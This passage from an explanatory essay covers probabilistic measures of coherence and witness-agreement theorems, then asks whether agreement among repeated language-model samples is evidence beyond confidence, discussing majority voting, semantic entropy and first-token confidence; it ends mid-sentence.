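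Contradictory claims also cause problems. The Shogenji ratio and Douven and Meijs's measure are undefined if any claim has a probability of zero, because they would require dividing by zero. In *Inconsistency as a touchstone for coherence measures* (2015), Schippers and Siebel found that most measures in their original form handle inconsistent sets badly, though many can be adapted. For example, suppose one witness says the robber was suspect 1 or 2, another says suspect 2 or 3, and a third says suspect 1 or 3. Any two of them could be right, but not all three. The original overlap measure gives this set zero, the same score as a set in which every witness contradicts every other. The adapted version gives the first set 0.17 and the second zero. This difference matters for long texts, where a single contradiction reduces the simple measures to zero however well everything else fits.

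Test cases are limited evidence for a measure of coherence, because philosophers sometimes disagree about the right verdict. Ken Akiba claimed that "the die landed on 2" is as coherent with "2 or 4" as with "2, 4 or 6", because it entails both. According to Koscholke and colleagues, who draw on an earlier survey of test cases by Koscholke, this is the only two-claim case where the overlap measure doesn't match the proposed verdict. They side with Shogenji and Olsson, who reject Akiba's verdict because "2 or 4" is more specific and so agrees more closely with "2". They also concede that several of the remaining cases depend on intuitions about overlap, which favours their own measure.

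*Probabilistic coherence measures* (2017) tested cases from this literature in psychological experiments and found that Roche's measure best described people's judgements of coherence. That measure rises with the individual strength of the claims. If the result applies to longer texts, readers who find a biography coherent may partly be judging that each claim is plausible by itself.

### Two principles that conflict

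Philosophers also choose measures by general principles. One, Agreement, requires coherence to increase if every part of a set becomes more probable given every other part. Another, Dependence, requires a fixed neutral value for independent claims, a higher value for claims that are positively related throughout, and a lower value for claims that are negatively related throughout. Schippers proved in 2014 that no measure can satisfy both principles in general. Koscholke and colleagues conclude that there are at least two kinds of coherence and that each needs its own measure.

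Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, reject Agreement instead. They imagine that Mr A has a 90% chance of going to a party. Ms B tends to avoid him, so she has a 60% chance of going if he does and a 90% chance if he doesn't. At a second party, Mr A has only a 10% chance of going, but Ms B likes his company, so she has a 50% chance of going if he does and a 10% chance if he doesn't. Hartmann and Trpin think that reports of both attending fit together better at the second party. Agreement implies the opposite, because the probability that either person attends, given that the other does, is higher at the first party. Overlap is also higher at the first party (0.55 versus 0.26), while the Shogenji ratio is higher at the second (3.57 versus 0.95).

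This conflict also depends on a difference in individual probabilities. Mr A and Ms B have overall chances of 90% and 63% of attending the first party, but only 10% and 14% of attending the second. When the individual probabilities of two claims are fixed, their conditional probabilities and their dependence both increase exactly when their joint probability does, so the Shogenji ratio satisfies both principles.

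Dependence rarely applies to larger sets, because it doesn't cover those in which some claims support one another and others conflict. When Hartmann and Trpin generated 10,000 random probability distributions for sets of various sizes, the principle applied to 2,400 of the sets with three claims, 227 with four, nine with five and none with six. A biography with ten claims could easily contain both support and conflict, though biographies aren't random sets of claims.

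In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann think a definition of coherence should start from its role rather than from such partial intuitions. They define coherence as the property that, other things equal, raises our confidence in a set of reports when the sources are independent and partially reliable. Hartmann and Trpin similarly judge measures by how well they identify sets of true claims.

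### What the measures require from a language model

A list of confidences isn't enough to calculate any of these measures. For two claims, an evaluator also needs their joint probability or the probability of one given the other. For ten claims, the Shogenji ratio requires ten individual probabilities and one joint probability. The support measures require the probability of every combination of claims. Roche gives the number of comparisons for n claims as 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, which is 12 for three claims and 57,002 for ten.

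The evaluator must also decide what counts as one claim. *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation* argues that the leading measures give different results when the same beliefs are divided differently. For instance, joining two of the pairwise-linked claims into one lowers the Shogenji ratio from 1.95 to 0.244/(0.372 × 0.5), or 1.31, although the content is the same. Splitting a model-written biography into sentences could therefore give a different degree of coherence than splitting it into individual facts.

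Coherence also depends on whose probabilities the evaluator uses. The claims "the card is a heart" and "the card is red" have an overlap of 0.5 for a standard deck and 1 for a deck in which every red card is a heart. If the probabilities come from the language model, the measure describes how well its claims fit together according to the model's own estimates. If the model overestimates how many Clyde apprentices came from Glasgow, the first engineer's biography will look more coherent than it would with probabilities based on historical records.

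A model's answers may not determine a single coherence value. Suppose it gives the Glasgow childhood and the shipyard apprenticeship 80% each. In separate answers, it gives the apprenticeship a 95% chance if the childhood is true, and the childhood an 85% chance if the apprenticeship is true. The first conditional answer implies a joint probability of 0.76 and a Shogenji ratio of 1.19, but the second implies 0.68 and 1.06. No probability distribution is consistent with all four numbers, so the evaluator has to correct at least one of them before measuring how well the claims support each other.

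### Obeying the axioms of probability

In its other sense, "coherence" means that a set of numbers could all come from one probability distribution. Cruz (2022), in *Measuring coherence in reasoning*, describes it as logical consistency extended from truth and falsity to probabilities. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* treats it as a matter of degree, measuring how far a list of probabilities is from the nearest list that obeys the probability axioms.

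Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of warm rain, a 20% chance of cold rain and a 60% chance of rain of any kind. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall ten percentage points short. If distance is the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts, the nearest consistent forecasts are about 33.3%, 23.3% and 56.7%, and the distance is about 0.0033. The same method applies when a model answers a reworded question differently. If it gives 50% under one wording and 90% under another, the nearest single answer is 70% by squared distance, or 75% by a distance based on the logarithmic scoring rule.

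By this standard, both engineers' biographies are perfectly coherent. The three claims in each biography are logically unrelated, so many probability distributions give each claim a probability of 80%. The method can't distinguish the biography with the shipyard from the one with the bookbinder unless the model also supplies joint or conditional probabilities. Even then, it tests only whether the probabilities are compatible, not whether the claims support one another.

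Obeying the axioms does have a proven connection to accuracy. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* cites a theorem by Predd and colleagues about forecasts scored by a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting their true probabilities. If a list of forecasts violates the axioms, the nearest consistent list, by a distance matched to the scoring rule, gets a better total score whatever happens. For the weather forecasts, scored by squared error, the improvement is about 0.0033 in every case. Individual forecasts can still get worse. If no rain falls, the correction improves the forecast for rain of any kind but worsens those for warm rain and cold rain.

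## Does agreement between separate reports make each more likely to be true?

Coherence can't raise a claim's probability if that probability already takes account of every report. But Lewis and BonJour were arguing about how much agreement adds when each witness alone is weak evidence.

### Two witnesses and two claims

Olsson imagines a robbery in which a man called Robert is a suspect. Helen says Robert has a gun, and Peter says Robert is a professional criminal. Suppose each claim had a probability of 0.5 before anyone spoke (its prior probability), and each witness is four times as likely to make the statement if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, each report multiplies the odds on its claim by four. Helen's report alone raises the odds on the gun from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. Peter's report alone does the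 same for his claim.

If the two claims are unrelated, each stays at 0.8 after both reports, and the probability that both are true is 0.64. Suppose instead that guns and professional crime tend to go together, so that before the reports there was a 45% chance that both claims were true, a 45% chance that both were false and a 10% chance that exactly one was true. Each claim still has a prior of 0.5. To update, we multiply the probability of each case by how likely the two reports are in that case. Compared with when both claims are true, the reports are a quarter as likely if exactly one is false and a sixteenth as likely if both are.

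| Case | Prior | Weight | Prior × weight | After both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 0.45 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.894 |
| Exactly one true | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Both claims false | 0.45 | 1/16 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

The last column divides each product by the total of the products, 0.503. Each claim is true in the first case and in half of the second, so its probability is 0.894 + 0.025, or about 0.92. With the same priors and equally good witnesses, coherence has raised the probability of each claim from 0.80 to 0.92, and the probability that both are true from 0.64 to 0.89.

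This is consistent with the earlier result that coherence adds nothing to a claim whose probability is fixed. The 0.8 probability for the gun reflects Helen's report alone. Peter's report is also evidence about the gun, because in this example a professional criminal has a 90% chance of owning one. Once each claim has a probability of 0.92, coherence affects only the chance that both are true, which is 89% here and would be about 85% if the claims were unrelated.

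### What independence requires

Lewis required witnesses to be independent because otherwise, he pointed out, unreliable witnesses could make their reports more likely to be true by agreeing on a story beforehand. Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways independence can fail. In their murder case, one source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that he used a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Together, these reports lose their force as evidence if the sources have conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

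Olsson defines this requirement precisely as conditional independence. Once we know whether Robert is a professional criminal, neither the truth about the gun nor Helen's report should change the chance that Peter calls him one. The same must hold for Helen's report once we know about the gun.

This condition allows one report to make the other more likely. If each witness makes the statement 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, Helen's report raises the chance of Peter's report from 50% to about 64%. Her report makes the gun more likely, which makes a criminal career more likely, which in turn makes Peter's report more likely. The condition also allows the claims to be related. Olsson notes that otherwise two independent witnesses could never agree.

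Suppose instead that Peter knows nothing about Robert and calls him a professional criminal whenever he hears Helen mention a gun. Once Helen has mentioned one, Peter's report is certain to follow, so it doesn't change the probabilities. They stay at the values given by Helen's report alone, which are 0.8 for the gun, 0.74 for the criminal career and 0.72 for both. The two statements fit together as well as they did before, but Peter's no longer adds evidence.

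Agreement between two reports adds less when one is more likely to be a copy of the other. If Helen and Peter independently say that Robert has a gun, the probability that he has one rises from 0.5 to 0.94. A 10% chance that Peter is only repeating Helen lowers this to 0.92, and a 50% chance lowers it to 0.86. If he is certainly repeating her, it is 0.80, the same as with Helen's report alone.

### Reports that are worthless alone

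Lewis required each report to have some credibility of its own, a condition BonJour rejected. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* quotes a passage in which Lewis applies this condition to memory, holding that each recollection must be credible to some degree before we consider how it fits with the others.

Olsson proves that Lewis was right if conditional independence holds. When witnesses are exactly as likely to make a statement when it is false as when it is true, every case in the table above gets the same weight, so the reports leave all the probabilities unchanged. Olsson credits Michael Huemer with a similar proof from 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) observes that philosophers take these results, along with those of Bovens and Hartmann, to show that reports must support a claim individually before their coherence can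 support it further.

However, that conclusion depends on conditional independence, which witnesses can violate even if they have never met. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses. There is a 10% chance that both witnesses know who did it and are honest, and a 90% chance that both are protecting the culprit, in which case each independently names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One report alone is no evidence about suspect 7's guilt, because a witness has a 10% chance of naming him whether or not he is guilty. But if both witnesses name him, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 50%, because two liars would rarely pick the same innocent man.

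The reports fail Olsson's condition because they share a hidden cause, which is whether the witnesses are honest. BonJour had a similar case in mind, where agreement is evidence because false stories would have differed. BonJour's claim can therefore be right for witnesses who are honest or dishonest together, although it is wrong for witnesses whose reports meet the condition.

The amount of agreement needed to make a claim probable depends heavily on how credible each report is, though Lewis also thought we need only know that each has some credibility. If each witness is four times as likely to make a statement when it is true as when it is false, it takes three independent witnesses who agree to raise a claim's probability from 0.5 to above 0.95. If the ratio is only 10 to 9, it takes 28. Olsson objects to Lewis on similar grounds, arguing that a high degree of coherence doesn't by itself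 establish a high probability of truth.

### Bovens and Hartmann's theorem

The calculation for Helen and Peter extends to any number of equally reliable, independent witnesses. Let x be the rate at which a witness makes a false statement of this kind divided by the rate at which the witness makes a true one. An x of 0 means that a report is conclusive, and an x of 1 means that it is worthless. Let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false. For three claims, the probability that all are true after the reports is:

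P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Bovens and Hartmann published a theorem based on this formula in a 2003 book. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out four assumptions that seem reasonable:

- Coherence is a property of sets of claims of any size.
- It depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.
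- Any two sets can be ranked by how coherent they are.
- Other things equal, the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true after the reports.

The theorem shows that these assumptions contradict one another. The proof needs only two sets of claims, one more likely to be true when the witnesses are good and the other when they are poor. Coherence is a relation among the claims, so the ranking by coherence can't change with the witnesses' reliability. Whichever set we call more coherent will therefore be less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

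Their first example has two pairs of claims. The probabilities that neither, one or both claims are false are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 for the first pair, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 for the second. When x is 0.1, the second pair is more likely to be entirely true (0.85 versus 0.74). When x is 0.5, the first pair is more likely to be entirely true (0.35 versus 0.29).

The first pair was twice as likely to be entirely true before the reports, so one could object that the comparison is unfair. Bovens and Hartmann agree that this starting probability, the joint prior, could also be held equal. They show that fixing it removes the conflict for pairs on all the existing measures of coherence, but not for larger sets. Their example has two triples, each with a joint prior of 0.05. The probabilities of one, two and three false claims are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 for the first triple, and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05 for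 the second. When x is 0.1, the probability that all three claims are true after the reports is 0.61 for the first triple and 0.65 for the second. When x is 0.5, it is 0.17 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

The claims in these triples differ in individual strength, with an average prior of 0.28 in the first and 0.42 in the second, so the example doesn't show whether the order can still change when every claim has the same prior. With two claims, the order can't change. For example, if both have a prior of 0.5, the formula reduces to a₀ / (a₀(1 − x)² + x), which rises with the joint prior a₀ at every level of reliability. A calculation with two other sets, each made up of three interchangeable claims, shows that the order can change with three claims.

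| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: all three true | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Prior: exactly two true | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Prior: exactly one true | 0 | 0.45 |
| Prior: none true | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Prior of each claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three true after the reports, x = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| All three true after the reports, x = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Each claim after the reports, x = 0.1 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
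| Each claim after the reports, x = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false. Before any reports, this is as likely as all three claims being true in Set 1, but only 60% as likely in Set 2, so Set 2 is more probable after good witnesses agree. Poor witnesses could easily be wrong about several claims, so the prior probability that all three are true matters more. That prior is higher for Set 1, which makes Set 1 more probable after poor witnesses agree. The order changes when x is about 0.25, the value for Helen and Peter.

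Set 1 scores higher than Set 2 on all six coherence measures compared earlier. For example, its Shogenji ratio is 2.4 rather than 2.0, and its overlap is 0.50 rather than 0.29. So even when every claim has the same prior, a higher score on these measures doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth.

Both sets are still much more likely to be entirely true than three unrelated claims with the same priors, which have a 0.75 probability of all being true when x is 0.1 and 0.30 when x is 0.5. The example shows that we can't always tell which of two coherent sets is more likely to be entirely true without knowing how reliable the witnesses are, not that coherence is useless.

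### What should be held equal?

Much of the dispute over the theorem concerns the phrase "other things equal". Bovens and Hartmann hold the reliability of the witnesses and the joint prior fixed. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, propose fixing the prior of each claim instead of the joint prior. Olsson would fix only the reliability and independence of the witnesses.

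The joint prior is the product of the individual priors multiplied by the Shogenji ratio, so holding it fixed while the ratio rises means the product of the individual priors must fall. Three unrelated claims with a joint prior of 0.125 could have a prior of 0.5 each, whereas three equivalent claims would have only 0.125 each. Meijs and Douven compare two sets of claims with equal joint priors. In one, the claims are that a chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. In the other, they are that a bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. The claims about the bird clearly fit together better, yet the unrelated claims are more likely to be true at some levels of reliability.

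Olsson objects to fixing priors of either kind. He thinks two properties are separable only if fixing one leaves the other free to take any value. If the product of two claims' priors is 0.9, their Shogenji ratio can't exceed about 1.11, so by his standard individual strength and coherence aren't separable. He also argues against fixing the number of claims. Suppose two witnesses to a die roll both report a one. In another case, 99 witnesses report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two". The first set of reports overlaps perfectly and the second doesn't, but the second is much better evidence that the die landed on one.

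Meijs and Douven reply that a comparison can be informative even if fixing one property narrows the range of the other. Their condition also suits an evaluator who already has a confidence score for each claim and wants to know what coherence adds.

Meijs and Douven say they know of no counterexample under their condition. A counterexample would be two sets with equal individual priors, where the intuitively more coherent set fails to be more probable at some level of reliability. Sets 1 and 2 are such a case if the measures are a fair guide to intuition. Meijs and Douven suggest that, if someone finds a counterexample, a defender of coherence could deny that the intuition is clear or hold something else fixed.

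Fixing the joint prior as well as the individual ones keeps the order of the sets from changing when there are three claims, but not when there are four. For example, take two sets in which the probabilities of zero to four false claims are (0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.14, 0.04, 0.30, 0.22). Both have a joint prior of 0.30 and an average individual prior of 0.5. When x is 0.25, the posterior probability that all four claims are true is 0.882 for the first set and 0.875 for the second. When x is 0.75, it is 0.480 for the first and 0.481 for the second. The extra condition has made the reversal tiny.

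Bovens and Hartmann would rather give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. They divide the probability that a set is true after the reports by what it would have been if every witness had reported a single fact with the same prior probability as the whole set. One set is more coherent than another only if this ratio is at least as high at every level of reliability. Set 2 scores higher when x is 0.1 (0.93 to 0.91), but Set 1 scores higher when x is 0.5 (0.775 to 0.753), so neither is more coherent than the other.

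Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, thinks that such a drastic step may be unnecessary. The theorem wouldn't apply to a measure that gave the same value to any two sets whose order depends on the witnesses' reliability. Meijs and Douven make the same point. Either way, a ranking that holds for all witnesses has to leave some pairs of sets undecided.

A ranking can also be useful without holding for all witnesses. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argues that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide to it, and that several of the proposed measures do so. With Sets 1 and 2, for example, someone who always preferred Set 1 because it is more coherent would be right whenever x is above about 0.25. When that choice is right, the probability that all three claims are true is up to about six and a half percentage points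 higher for Set 1 than for Set 2, and when it is wrong, the probability is less than two points lower.

### Several pieces of evidence for one hypothesis

So far, the question has been whether the reported claims are true. Often, we care about something else that they are evidence for. *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* (Shogenji, 2007) gives the example of Sarah, who has persistent nausea, remembers a recent activity that could have made her pregnant, and hears from her doctor that a preliminary test was positive. She has no doubt about these facts and wants to know whether she is pregnant.

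Shogenji assumes that the facts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether Sarah is pregnant, none of them makes another more or less likely. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds on pregnancy as the prior odds multiplied by one factor for each fact, which is how much more likely that fact is if she is pregnant than if she isn't. If the prior odds and the individual factors are fixed, coherence among the facts can't change the odds on pregnancy.

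Yet coherence seems to matter in Sarah's case. If the test had been negative, her evidence would have been less coherent, and she would have been less confident. Shogenji's explanation is that a negative test is also weaker evidence of pregnancy in itself. For two pieces of evidence, the link between coherence and individual support is exact. If h is the prior of the hypothesis, and u and v are its probabilities given each piece of evidence alone, then:

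Shogenji ratio of the evidence = 1 + (u − h)(v − h) / (h(1 − h))

Suppose h is 0.5 and each of two pieces of evidence alone would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.8. The ratio is then 1.36, and together they raise the probability to 0.94. If the second piece alone would raise it only to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.12 and the combined probability to 0.86. If the second piece alone would lower it to 0.2, the ratio is 0.64 and the two pieces cancel out, leaving the probability at 0.5. In these examples, the hypothesis is more probable when the evidence fits together better, but someone who already knows u and v learns nothing more from the ratio.

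This seems to contradict the case of Helen and Peter, where coherence raised each claim from 0.80 to 0.92. But we get the same 0.92 if we treat the two reports as evidence for one hypothesis, that Robert has a gun. Helen's report alone gives the gun a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4:1. Peter's report makes it 80% likely that Robert is a professional criminal. The gun is 90% likely if he is and 10% likely if he isn't, so Peter's report alone gives it a probability of 0.74, or odds of about 2.85:1. Since the prior odds were even, we can multiply the two odds to get about 11.4:1, or 0.92.

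The two arguments hold different things fixed. In the witness case, we fixed how strongly each report supports its own claim, so how much Peter's report could support the claim about the gun depended on the connection between the two claims. Shogenji fixes how strongly each report supports the hypothesis, and that support already reflects the connection. If the two claims had been unrelated, Peter's report would have left the probability of the gun claim at 0.5, which is odds of 1:1, and multiplying by those odds would have changed nothing.

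An evaluator who knows how strongly each answer supports or undermines a particular claim can combine those figures and ignore coherence. If the evaluator knows only how strongly each answer supports its own claim, they also need to know how the claims are connected.

### When the witnesses' reliability is unknown

Bovens and Hartmann's example assumes that we know how reliable the witnesses are. Olsson thinks this misses the situation that interested Lewis, in which we start out unsure of their reliability and may revise our opinion after hearing them. In Olsson's model, each witness either always tells the truth or answers at random, and r is the chance that a given witness is a truth-teller. A random witness makes a statement with probability equal to the statement's prior, whether or not the statement is true.

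Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect. The Shogenji ratio for two identical claims is 1 divided by their prior probability, so it is 4 if there are four equally likely suspects and 20 if there are 20.

| | Four suspects | Twenty suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji ratio | 4 | 20 |
| Named suspect is guilty, r = 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Named suspect is guilty, r = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| A given witness is a truth-teller, r = 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
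| A given witness is a truth-teller, r = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

When truth-tellers are common, agreement on one of 20 suspects is better evidence than agreement on one from a smaller pool, because two random witnesses would seldom name the same person out of 20. But agreement is probably a coincidence if truth-tellers are rare, even with 20 suspects, and the lower prior of each suspect then matters more. Olsson proves that for any two priors below 0.5, one can choose the share of truth-tellers, r, so that the agreed claim is more probable in either case, and he extends the argument to all priors. Any measure of coherence that distinguishes between such cases must therefore sometimes rank them in the wrong order.

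The theorem does not apply to the overlap measure, because that measure gives every perfect agreement the same score, 1. Olsson considers this a serious drawback, since agreement on one of 20 suspects can be much better evidence than agreement on one of four. Meijs and Douven readily accept it because they doubt that people have clear intuitions about which of two perfect agreements is more coherent.

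The theorem's cases differ in the prior of the claim, which is part of individual strength, so the theorem does not show that agreement is uninformative when individual strength is fixed. When two witnesses agree completely, fixing that prior and r determines the result, so no difference in coherence remains to compare.

The last two rows of the table show a more regular pattern. Whatever the value of r, the more striking agreement makes it more likely that a witness is a truth-teller. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) argues that this link to reliability may be what justifies our everyday trust in coherent testimony. It calls a measure reliability-conducive if more coherence, by that measure, implies a higher probability that the witnesses are reliable. *Coherence reasoning and reliability* (Schubert, 2012) finds that when any number of witnesses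 give equivalent reports, only the Shogenji ratio has this property. *Is coherence conducive to reliability?* (Schubert, 2012) then proves that no measure has it in general.

Schubert and Olsson did find that a higher Shogenji ratio makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable in an important case, where they are either all reliable or all unreliable. Olsson's model shows why. If all the witnesses tell the truth, the probability of hearing these reports is the probability that all the claims are true. If they all answer at random, it is the product of the claims' individual prior probabilities. The first divided by the second is the Shogenji ratio, so the reports multiply the odds that the witnesses are reliable by that ratio.

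In this model, coherence also makes each claim more probable. Suppose the witnesses have a 50% chance of all being truth-tellers, and each of three claims has a prior probability of 0.5. A single report of a claim raises its probability to 0.75. If the claims are unrelated, each is still at 0.75 after all three reports. If they are related as in Set 1, the odds that the witnesses are truth-tellers rise from 1:1 to 2.4:1, and the probability of each claim rises to 0.85. For Set 2, it rises to 0.83. Set 1 gives the higher probability whatever the initial chance that the witnesses are truth-tellers, so the reversal found with independent witnesses of known reliability does not occur.

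But this result depends on how unreliable witnesses choose what to say. Olsson's random witnesses choose each statement without regard to the others, so they seldom produce a coherent story, whereas a skilled liar chooses details that fit together. If unreliable witnesses produced each combination of claims as often as it occurs in the world, they would be as likely as truth-tellers to tell a coherent story, and their reports would not change the odds that they are reliable. In the example, the probability of each claim would stay at 0.75 however well the three fit together.

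People may be especially likely to misjudge consistency within a single source's account. According to research that Schubert and Olsson review, agreement between witnesses makes them seem more credible, but consistency within one witness's testimony has a larger effect. Yet one witness can easily keep a false story consistent, while separate witnesses who haven't conferred would tell the same false story only by chance. The Glasgow engineer's biography also comes from one source. If a language model wrote it by combining details that usually go together, the model would resemble the skilled liar more than the random witness, so how well the details fit is weak evidence that it knew anything about the man.

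## Is agreement among repeated samples anything more than confidence?

Independent witnesses who agree can make a claim almost certain, even if each is only moderately reliable. Ten matching samples from a language model are much weaker evidence because they all come from the same model. If the model has learned something false about the topic, the error can affect every sample.

The samples are independent only in a narrower sense. For a given model, prompt and temperature, every possible answer has a fixed probability, and these probabilities make up the model's answer distribution. Each run draws from this distribution without regard to the other runs, so the probability of a particular series of K answers is a simple product:

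P(a₁, …, aₖ | distribution) = p(a₁) × … × p(aₖ)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which answer is true. Once we know the distribution, the samples are equally likely whether the model's favourite answer is right or wrong, and Bayes' theorem then leaves the probability where it was:

P(answer is true | distribution, samples) = P(answer is true | distribution)

For example, suppose a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time on each of 100 questions, and that this answer is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. The chance that ten samples all give that answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whether or not it is right. We should therefore see ten matching samples on about 28 of the questions where the answer is right and seven of those where it is wrong. That is 80% accuracy, the same as over all 100 questions, so someone who already knew the 90% figure learns nothing more from the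 match about whether the answer is right.

### What agreement estimates

Agreement among samples helps evaluators estimate a model's answer distribution, which they rarely know. Suppose that on half of a model's questions, its favourite answer has a probability of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. On the other half, the favourite has a probability of 0.5 and is right 40% of the time. Before sampling, the favourite has a 60% chance of being right. If nine of ten samples give the same answer, the question almost certainly belongs to the first half, and the chance rises to 79%. More samples can't raise it above 80%, because they only help identify which half the question belongs to, and the evaluator is already nearly sure of that.

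If an answer has probability p, the share of K samples that give it has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(p(1 − p)/K). This is about 0.14 when p is 0.7 and K is 10, so agreement of 0.6 or 0.8 would be unsurprising. Halving the error takes 40 samples. Small samples also tend to overstate agreement, because the evaluator reports the share of whichever answer was most common. With two samples, that share is either 0.5 or 1, even if no answer has a probability above 0.1.

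*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement as a confidence score for 11 models on nine sets of reasoning problems, with 40 samples per question. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For LLaMA-70B, agreement scored 0.154 and token probability scored 0.252. For GPT-4, agreement scored 0.119 and the better of two kinds of stated confidence scored 0.154.

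These results show that agreement is a good confidence score, but not that it adds information to the other scores, because Lyu and colleagues did not combine them. The Brier score also penalises a measure whose values do not match how often answers are right, even if it ranks the answers well. Their token measure, an average probability per token, can have this problem.

In a further test with GPT-3.5-turbo, the improvement from extra samples mostly stopped after 15 to 20, as expected from the sampling argument. With K samples, random error in the agreement adds about p(1 − p)/K to the Brier score, where p is the probability that a sample gives the answer being scored. When p is 0.7, that is 0.07 with three samples, about 0.01 with 20 and 0.005 with 40. If every sample were independent evidence about the truth, the score would keep falling towards zero.

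Lyu and colleagues also measured features of the distribution that agreement ignores. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 50% of the time. It might give one other answer 49% of the time, or divide the remaining 50% equally among nine others. Agreement is 0.5 in both cases, but the gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in the first and 0.44 in the second. For GPT-4, this gap had a slightly better Brier score than agreement (0.114). The whole distribution can therefore be more informative than the probability of the most common answer, although further samples add nothing once the distribution is known.

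### Majority voting

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 11 samples is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

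When there are many possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more probable than each wrong answer. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and six wrong answers 10% of the time each will almost always be right after enough votes. Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some questions. Suppose each question has two options, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 20% of the time on the other three. A single sample is right 48% of the time overall. With unlimited votes, overall accuracy rises to 70%, but accuracy on the other three questions falls from 20% to zero.

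*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Bahuguna that tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other.

One remedy is to give more weight to votes the model is more confident in. This could change the winner even with unlimited samples, because a less frequent answer might have higher confidence. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes a method by Taubenfeld and colleagues that weights each vote by P(True). It needed over 40% fewer samples on average to match the accuracy of plain voting.

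Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight models on five benchmarks, using eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correcting for multiple comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the remaining cases. The two results are compatible if confidence mostly makes up for having too few samples, which matters less with eight.

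### Why one output may not be enough

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can read each option's probability directly. Sampling would estimate the same numbers more slowly and less accurately. For most other answers, one output doesn't reveal the answer's total probability, because many different outputs can give the same answer.

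Agreement among samples can differ from the probability of any single string, partly because the same answer can have several wordings. Suppose a model gives "Glasgow" 35%, "the city of Glasgow" 25%, "Glasgow, Scotland" 20% and "Edinburgh" 20%. The most probable string has only a 35% chance, but the model names Glasgow 80% of the time. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy to deal with this problem, which groups sampled answers by meaning and then calculates the entropy of the groups. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example it is 1.36 for the four strings (using natural logarithms) but 0.50 for the two cities.

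Reasoning creates a harder problem. Many models write out their working before answering, and different runs can reach the same answer by different routes. The answer's total probability is a sum over all of them:

P(answer) = Σ P(path) × P(answer | path)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning paths lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15. By the end of any path, the final number may have a token probability of 99% because the preceding steps all but determine it. A single output would then show 99% whichever answer it reached. There are too many possible paths to add up their probabilities, so repeated sampling is the practical way to estimate the 60%.

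According to Althoubi, Bahuguna found that samples that disagreed with the majority were as committed to their final answers as those that agreed. Their median margin in log probability was 20.52 nats, a probability ratio of about 800 million to one. Margins this large show how firmly the reasoning has fixed the answer, but they are little help in deciding which reasoning to trust.

Althoubi's own experiments suggest the same. The entropy of the tokens in a single answer predicted correctness inconsistently. Within one model, its AUROC ranged from 0.389, which is worse than guessing, to 0.803 across benchmarks. The entropy of the eight sampled answers predicted correctness much more consistently, with average AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879 for the eight models.

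### First-token confidence against ten samples

Short factual answers are a good test of the sampling argument because the first word often determines the answer. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) calls sampling an "expensive Monte Carlo" method (one that estimates a quantity from random draws) for measuring uncertainty that is already largely visible in the first token.

Their confidence measure requires one output, generated at temperature 0. They find the first token that belongs to the answer itself, take the 100 most probable tokens at that position and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. If H is the entropy of these probabilities, then:

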